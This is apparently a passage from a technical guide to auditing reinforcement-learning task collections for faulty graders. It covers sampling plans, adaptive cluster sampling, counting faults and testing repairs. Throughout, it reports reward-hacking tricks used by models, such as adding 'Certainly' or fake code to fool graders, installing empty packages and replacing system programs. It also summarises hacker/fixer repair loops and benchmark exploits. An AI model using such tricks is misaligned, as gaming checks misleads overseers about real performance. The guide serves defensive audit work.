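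An auditor can sometimes predict before training which tasks will reward wrong answers. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied 250 short programming problems, each graded by about three tests. Zhang had an untrained model write 16 programs for each problem, then measured what share of the programs that passed these tests failed a larger set averaging 105 tests per problem. This share predicted well which problems would later reward failing programs during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. About half of those rewards came from 18 of the 250 problems. The method needs a stronger set of tests for comparison, which many collections lack.

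### Does a shared flaw do more harm than scattered ones?

Suppose 500 tasks accept wrong answers. If they share one faulty grader, a model may be able to earn the reward on all of them with a single habit, such as writing a phrase the grader always accepts. If each task has its own weak test, the model may need 500 different wrong answers. This suggests that a shared flaw does more harm than scattered ones. The training experiments support parts of this argument, but none compares equal numbers of tasks with shared and scattered flaws.

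Zhang's experiment covers scattered flaws, since each problem has its own tests. Zhang trained the same model on the same problems with either the original, weaker tests or the larger set, and fixed the main analysis in advance. Each version had five runs of 400 steps. The models trained with the original tests earned 8.4 points more reward during training but did only 0.20 points worse on new problems, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75 points on that gap.

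Zhang also found no growth in the share of rewards going to failing programs, even in runs twice as long with two other models. For one of them, though, the test could easily have missed a moderate rise. The untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake, so training seems to have rewarded existing errors without teaching the models to seek out weak tests. Just under half of the rewarded programs that failed the larger set were definitely wrong, and many of the others failed because of defects in the extra tests. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and the problems were short, so the harm could be greater for larger models or longer tasks.

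Egashira and colleagues tested shared flaws, because one grader scored every task from their generator. The results varied greatly with the fault:

| Fault in the grader | Effect on the model's true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Moderate random errors | Slower improvement, similar final level |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | Slower improvement, similar final level |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Stops improving too early |
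| Accepts any reply containing "Certainly" | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any reply containing "python" | Falls almost to zero |

With the "Certainly" fault, the model mostly kept doing the arithmetic and added the word at the start. With the "python" fault, it learned to write something that looked like code, followed by an arbitrary number. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% and 0.6%, respectively, compared with 85.6% with a correct grader. The initial rate of false acceptances did not predict the outcome well. Egashira and colleagues saw accuracy collapse even when that rate started very low.

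This experiment doesn't settle the comparison either. Its random errors affected individual replies and changed between attempts, whereas a scattered flaw affects the same task on every attempt. Zhang's weak tests did stay with their tasks but, unlike the "python" fault, they passed only programs that nearly worked. The difference in harm could therefore come from how easy each flaw is to exploit rather than how many tasks share it.

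The loophole that Li and colleagues studied was available on every task, and cheating remained common when they checked replies at random. This shows that exploiting a shared flaw can still earn reward despite a partial audit. However, the model had learned to cheat before the comparison began, and no run had scattered flaws instead of a shared one.

In their survey, Gupta and Joshi conclude that the outcome depends more on whether a model can learn to trigger an error than on how often the error occurs. Some shared flaws are therefore fairly harmless. A futoshiki puzzle that contradicts its stored solution wastes training time, but a model can't get more reward by exploiting the contradiction. The most worrying shared flaws are those that let a model get credit for wrong work through a simple habit. Auditors therefore have good reason to spend more time on shared graders than the number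 of tasks that use them would suggest, though the experiments don't show how much more.

### A combined plan and its cost

A hypothetical collection has 100,000 tasks. Of these, 60,000 come from 120 generators that share 30 graders. The other 40,000 are software repairs, each with its own tests, and they share 20 log parsers and the parsers' container images. One harness runs all the tasks. The hours below assume that a software task takes half an hour to check and any other task takes ten minutes.

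| Step | Quantity | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Trace tasks to shared code and list the families | Once | 24 |
| Read the generators | 120 at 1 hour | 120 |
| Read the shared graders and try wrong replies on them | 30 at 3 hours | 90 |
| Read the log parsers and inspect their images | 20 at 2 hours | 40 |
| Read the harness | Once | 16 |
| Check six tasks from each generator | 720 tasks | 120 |
| Check four tasks from each log-parser family | 80 tasks | 40 |
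| Check a random sample of the whole collection | 300 tasks | 90 |
| Total | | 540 |

This takes one person about 13 or 14 weeks. The reviewer reads each generator's code first to learn which settings to test. Of the six tasks from each generator, two use the default settings, one uses the lowest setting for every parameter, and one uses the highest. The other two lie on either side of a limit that the reviewer found in the code. For the grader with the loose tolerance, one of these would have an answer just below 10,000 and the other just above it.

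If a fault affects half of a family's default tasks, checking two of them will expose it 75% of the time. The plan relies on the reading and the extreme settings to find rarer faults. The extreme tasks can't count towards the flaw rate, because they don't represent the collection. The default tasks can be used in a stratified estimate if the auditor weights each family by its size.

Different reviewers should check the random sample, without seeing the list of flaws from the earlier steps. Their main job is to find out whether that list is complete. If they find no unlisted flaws in the 300 tasks, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that such flaws affect less than 1% of the collection, provided the reviewers notice every flaw. The sample also gives an unbiased estimate of the overall flaw rate. If 15% of tasks are flawed, the margin of error is about 4 points.

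If auditors spent all 540 hours on random tasks, they could check about 1,800 and reduce that margin to 1.6 or 1.7 points. But the sample would still have a 41% chance of containing no task from a given family of 50 tasks. Under the combined plan, auditors read the code of every family and check several of its tasks.

The audit is still weakest on the software repairs, because nobody can read 40,000 separate sets of tests and the random sample includes only about 120 of them. If a third of those tasks were flawed, roughly the rate that *Veritas* reports for DeepSWE, the margin of error for this part of the collection would be about 8 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 would take about 220 more software tasks, or 110 hours.

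With only half the budget, the auditor could keep the family list, the shared graders, the harness and the random sample, which together take 220 hours. The remaining 50 hours would cover reading and sampling 25 generators at two hours each. Those should be the generators that training will use most.

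## What should an auditor do after finding a flaw?

A flawed task is often the first sign of a fault in code that many other tasks use. The auditor therefore has to find the faulty code, work out which tasks it affects and check that a repair doesn't cause new problems. Reading more related tasks helps with all of this, but counting them as part of the random sample would inflate the estimated flaw rate.

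### From one bad task to the code behind it

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a revision of a benchmark of 731 software repairs. In one task, every correct fix had to update an example configuration file that the hidden tests also edited. The grader restored the project's test code before adding the hidden tests, but it left the configuration file as the model had changed it, so the hidden tests failed to install and the grader recorded a failure. The fault was in the step that resets files, not in the task itself. It caused 44 failed runs across two models on the old version, and none after the repair.

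An auditor can often locate a fault like this by changing one component at a time. If a correct reply also fails on a task with the same parser but a different generator, the fault is likely in the parser. If it fails only with the original generator, the auditor should check that generator first.

The auditor should next list the tasks that run the faulty code. In the earlier example of a parser that ignores minus signs, 40 of 400 generators use the parser. If each contributes 250 tasks, 10,000 tasks run the faulty code, but the fault affects only those whose answers contain a negative number. A short script can count the affected tasks exactly, so the auditor doesn't need to estimate their number from a sample. The auditor should still test a few tasks from each of the 40 generators, with and without negative answers, in case the parser has a second fault or the diagnosis is wrong.

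Faults in shared code can affect very different numbers of tasks. Dan and colleagues changed the grading of these numbers of tasks:

| Fault | Tasks changed |
|---|---|
| The grader for the Go language tested the whole project and ran out of memory or time | 253 |
| The test runner started up to 128 processes at once and crashed | 239 |
| A parser for JavaScript test results dropped failures and assigned tests to the wrong file | 47 |
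| The container image lacked files needed to compile the code | 5 |

These are the tasks that received each repair. The number that had ever given a wrong verdict may be smaller.

The auditor should also look for the same mistake in code that isn't shared. Zhong and colleagues audited command-line tasks and found similar tricks in different collections, such as reading answers from unprotected files or replacing a system program with a script that prints the expected output.

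A task with one flaw may have others. In one of Zhong and colleagues' tasks, a model must set up a virtual display with three screen sizes. Models cheated in three ways, and blocking any one of them would leave the other two. They installed empty packages with the right names, started a dummy process that looked like the display server, or replaced the program that reports screen sizes.

### Why follow-up inflates the flaw rate

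Ecologists also search more closely around a finding, because observers who see a rare bird at one site are likely to find more at neighbouring sites. In *Adaptive Cluster Sampling* (1989), the statistician Steven Thompson worked out how to estimate an average from such a search. The surveyor draws a random sample, adds the neighbours of every unit that meets some condition, and does the same for any neighbours that also meet it. In Thompson's illustration, an initial sample of 10 squares on a map grows to 45.

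In an audit, an auditor who finds a flawed task reads its neighbours, which are the other tasks in its family. Suppose a collection has 1,000 tasks in 50 families of 20. Two families are wholly flawed and two others have five flawed tasks each, so 50 tasks, or 5%, are flawed. The auditor draws 40 tasks at random and finds two flawed ones, one from a wholly flawed family and one from a family with five flawed tasks. If the sample included no other tasks from those two families, reading the rest of both adds 38 tasks. The auditor has then read 78 tasks and found 25 flawed ones.

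The plain average is 25/78, or 32%, more than six times the true rate, because the auditor added tasks only where there was already a flaw. The simplest remedy is to estimate the rate from the first 40 tasks alone, which gives 2/40, or 5%. PNNL's *Adaptive Cluster Sampling for Estimating a Mean*, a guide to survey software from a US national laboratory, confirms that the usual formulas are unbiased for the initial sample but not for the full one.

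Thompson also gives a correction that uses the follow-up. The flawed tasks in one family form a *network*: drawing any one of them leads the auditor to all the others. A network of x tasks is more likely to come up in the first sample if x is large, and the correction divides x by that chance. If the first sample has n of the N tasks in the collection, the chance is

α = 1 − C(N − x, n) / C(N, n)

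and the estimated flaw rate is the sum of x/α over the networks found, divided by N. The example has N = 1,000 and n = 40:

| Flawed tasks in the family (x) | Chance of finding the network (α) | x/α |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.56 | 35.6 |
| 5 | 0.185 | 27.0 |

The total is about 63 flawed tasks, or 6.3%. The estimate depends on the first sample, but its average over all possible first samples is exactly 5%. The sound tasks that the auditor read in the second family don't enter the formula, because the auditor read them only as a result of the finding.

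The correction reduces the standard error from 3.4 percentage points for the first 40 tasks to 2.9. However, follow-up adds about 28 tasks on average, and a plain random sample of 68 tasks would have a standard error of 2.6 points. In this example, follow-up is good for finding flawed tasks but inefficient for estimating their share.

This can change when both the sample and the networks are larger. Zhang (2020), in *Sampling designs for epidemic prevalence estimation*, simulated a population of 100,000 people, 1% of them infected, in which surveyors traced the contacts of every case they found. With networks of 100 cases, tracing expanded an initial sample of 1,630 people to about 2,420 and gave a relative standard error of 15%, compared with 20% for a random sample of the same final size. With an initial sample of 1,000, tracing was as precise as a random sample of the same final size.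 With networks of two cases, tracing brought almost no benefit.

The correction also requires the auditor to know the size of each network. That is easy if a script can identify the affected tasks, but otherwise the auditor may have to read whole families. Most auditors can avoid this by estimating the flaw rate from the first random sample alone. They can then stop the follow-up whenever they know enough about the flaw.

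### Counting faults and counting tasks

An audit report should give both the number of distinct faults and the number of tasks they affect. In practice, auditors can count mistakes as one fault if a single change to the code would remove them all.

Either total can mislead on its own. Suppose two suppliers each deliver 10,000 tasks:

| | Supplier P | Supplier Q |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct faults | 3 | 60 |
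| Affected tasks | 900 | 300 |

A laboratory that counted only faults would think Q's work was twenty times worse than P's, although P's collection has three times as many flawed tasks. If it counted only flawed tasks, it would prefer Q's collection and might not expect the repairs to take so long. At four hours per fault, engineers would need 12 hours to repair P's collection and 240 to repair Q's.

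Reported progress also depends on whether the auditor counts faults or flawed tasks. If one of P's faults affects 880 tasks and the other two affect 10 each, an engineer who repairs the two small ones has removed two thirds of the faults but only about 2% of the flawed tasks.

A task can have several faults, so adding up the tasks affected by each fault can overcount the flawed tasks. A task with several faults counts once in the total and remains flawed until engineers have repaired every fault. The report should therefore list the tasks affected by each fault and give a total without duplicates.

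In practice, auditors also have to decide whether to count changes to shared code as repairs. Dan and colleagues report that they repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. They counted a task as repaired only if one of its own files changed. The other 251 tasks changed only through improvements that every task received.

### Repairs that spread between tasks

Repairing shared code once can fix many tasks, but a bad repair spreads just as widely. Zhong and colleagues observed both effects when they used language models to repair graders. One model, the hacker, tries to earn reward without solving the task. A second, the fixer, changes the grader to block the trick. A solver then attempts the task honestly, and the system keeps the change only if the solver still passes. Fixers working on different tasks share repairs to common code through one repository.

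On KernelBench, whose tasks share a grader, the repository collected 171 changes from work on 45 tasks. The final grader for multiplying square matrices includes 15 of these changes, none of which was written for that task. Some of the 15 run the reference program and the submitted program in separate processes, and others protect the timer or make the random test inputs unpredictable.

Zhong and colleagues tested this grader with 133 attacks based on published exploits. The original grader rewarded 62% of them and the final one rewarded none. Sharing repairs helped most when the hacker could not read the grader's code. In that case, the resulting grader rewarded 52% of the attacks without sharing and 6% with it. When the hacker could read the code, the resulting grader rewarded only 2% even without sharing.

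To save time on KernelBench, the researchers used the stored reference solution as the solver. That solution never uses `load_inline`, a standard function for submitting custom GPU code, although the task instructions show models how to use it. One repair blocked this function along with the exploits. The loop accepted the change because the reference solution still passed, but the pass rate for honest solutions from Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 98% to zero.

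At one point, a fixer happened to test a solution that used `load_inline`, noticed the problem and narrowed the repair. The pass rate recovered to 94%. In the next rounds, the loop copied the broader repair back from the shared repository and the rate fell to zero again. After the loop ended, the researchers had a fixer relax the restrictions, which raised the pass rate of honest solutions to 98% without letting any of the test attacks through.

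Using a language model as the solver reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Zhong and colleagues did this on 77 Terminal-Bench tasks. Attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro without hints succeeded 39% of the time before the repairs and 17% after, but the share of honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76% to 65%. In one task, which involved debugging a statistical model, a new test compared the model's gradients with a reference. The test blocked a trick but also rejected solutions that added regularisation, a common technique. The repairs thus replaced some false acceptances with false rejections, which an audit that measured only successful attacks would have missed.

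Dan and colleagues guarded against false rejections by having a second engineer solve each task whose instructions they had edited. This engineer had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, and the edit went into the new version only if the engineer's solution passed. They also tested each of the 642 remaining tasks with its reference solution and with an empty attempt. Every reference solution passed and every empty attempt failed, but this check alone would have missed the `load_inline` problem.

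### Blocking one exploit is not enough

Rerunning the exploit that prompted a repair isn't enough to test the repair. Wang and colleagues had a coding agent patch the benchmarks that BenchJack had broken, and the original exploits then earned almost nothing. But when BenchJack audited the patched versions from scratch, it often found new exploits. Only four patches reduced the share of exploitable tasks by more than half.

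The difference depended largely on the benchmarks' original design. The new exploits still worked widely in SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, which didn't properly separate the model's work from the grader, and changing individual lines of code didn't fix that. Wang and colleagues repeatedly patched and audited four better-designed benchmarks. After three rounds, fewer than 10% of tasks in each were exploitable, and BenchJack could no longer exploit any in WebArena or OSWorld. These results depend on BenchJack's ability to find exploits, so a stronger attacker might still succeed.

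When each task has its own tests, fixing a flaw often means writing a new test that rejects the wrong solution. Rajan had a language model write such tests for SWE-bench Verified. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result on the correct solution, 65 (61.9%) rejected it. The causes included a wrong import path and a test that required the opposite of the documented behaviour. Adding these tests without checking them would have made it impossible to grade many solutions correctly.

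Rajan also used a language model to judge whether the new tests blocked the exploits. He could check 61 of its positive verdicts by running the code, and only 31 were right. In one set of repairs, the model judged 7 of 8 exploitable tasks to be fixed, but running the tests confirmed only one.

A useful new test has to pass on the correct solution and fail on the exploit. Rajan later applied this standard to 324 wrong fixes that had earned reward in a public training set, and obtained a suitable test for 290 of them. Even then, each test shows only that the grader now rejects one particular wrong fix, and another might still pass.

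Exploit files also need careful storage. Some of Rajan's repair runs read exploits from a results file that a later experiment had overwritten. Nineteen of the 20 exploits they targeted differed from the ones he had confirmed, and the software gave no error. An auditor can prevent this by saving each exploit with a hash and recording the version of the grader that accepted it.

Extensive repairs can still leave many flaws. Engineers spent 404 hours reviewing and repairing SWE-Bench Pro for Dan and colleagues, yet Rajan's attacks on the new version succeeded on 23 of 100 sampled tasks. Rajan looked only for wrong work that passed, while the engineers mostly corrected graders and instructions that could make correct work fail. When tasks had weak tests, the engineers usually removed the tasks instead of writing better tests.

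### What to sample again after a change

A clean result applies only to the code that the auditor tested. After engineers change a shared grader, every task that uses it has an unaudited grader, including tasks that the original fault never affected. Financial auditors can rely on earlier tests of a control if the control hasn't changed, but here the grader has changed.

How much to sample again depends on which code changed. The hypothetical collection from the combined plan has 100,000 tasks, with 120 generators and 30 graders for 60,000 of them and 20 log parsers for the rest. On average, a change would affect these numbers of tasks:

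| Code that changed | Tasks with unaudited code |
|---|---|
| One generator | 500 |
| One shared grader | 2,000 |
| One log parser | 2,000 |
| The harness | 100,000 |

After fixing the flaw, the auditor can start by regrading all saved replies, both correct and incorrect. Verdicts should change only where the flaw had made them wrong, so any other change needs an explanation. This takes little human time, but it can reveal only problems that the saved replies trigger.

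The auditor then draws a fresh random sample from all the tasks that run the changed code. If 59 sampled tasks are all sound, a flaw rate of 5% or more across the affected tasks is unlikely, whether the change affected 500 tasks or 100,000. At the review speeds in the earlier plan, checking 59 tasks takes about 10 hours for ordinary tasks and 30 for software repairs. After a change to the harness, a 5% flaw rate could mean 5,000 flawed tasks, so the auditor might prefer to sample 299, which is enough to make a rate of 1% or more unlikely. For each sampled task, the reviewer should try new attacks and correct solutions that use different methods from the reference solution.

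These checks should use the final version, after engineers have merged all the repairs. An auditor who checked the KernelBench grader when its pass rate was 94% would have approved a version that the next update overwrote. Auditing several repairs together also avoids drawing a new sample after each one.

Earlier results can still be useful after a repair. If only the grader changed, the auditor doesn't have to reread prompts and stored answers that were sound before. Clean readings also remain evidence about any family whose code hasn't changed. But the auditor can no longer use the original random sample to estimate the flaw rate of the whole collection. In the example with 1,000 tasks, suppose engineers correctly repair both families in which the auditor found flaws. Rereading the 40 sampled tasks would then reveal no flaws. Yet the other two flawed families still contain 25 flawed tasks,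 or 2.5% of the collection, so the auditor needs a new random sample to estimate the flaw rate.
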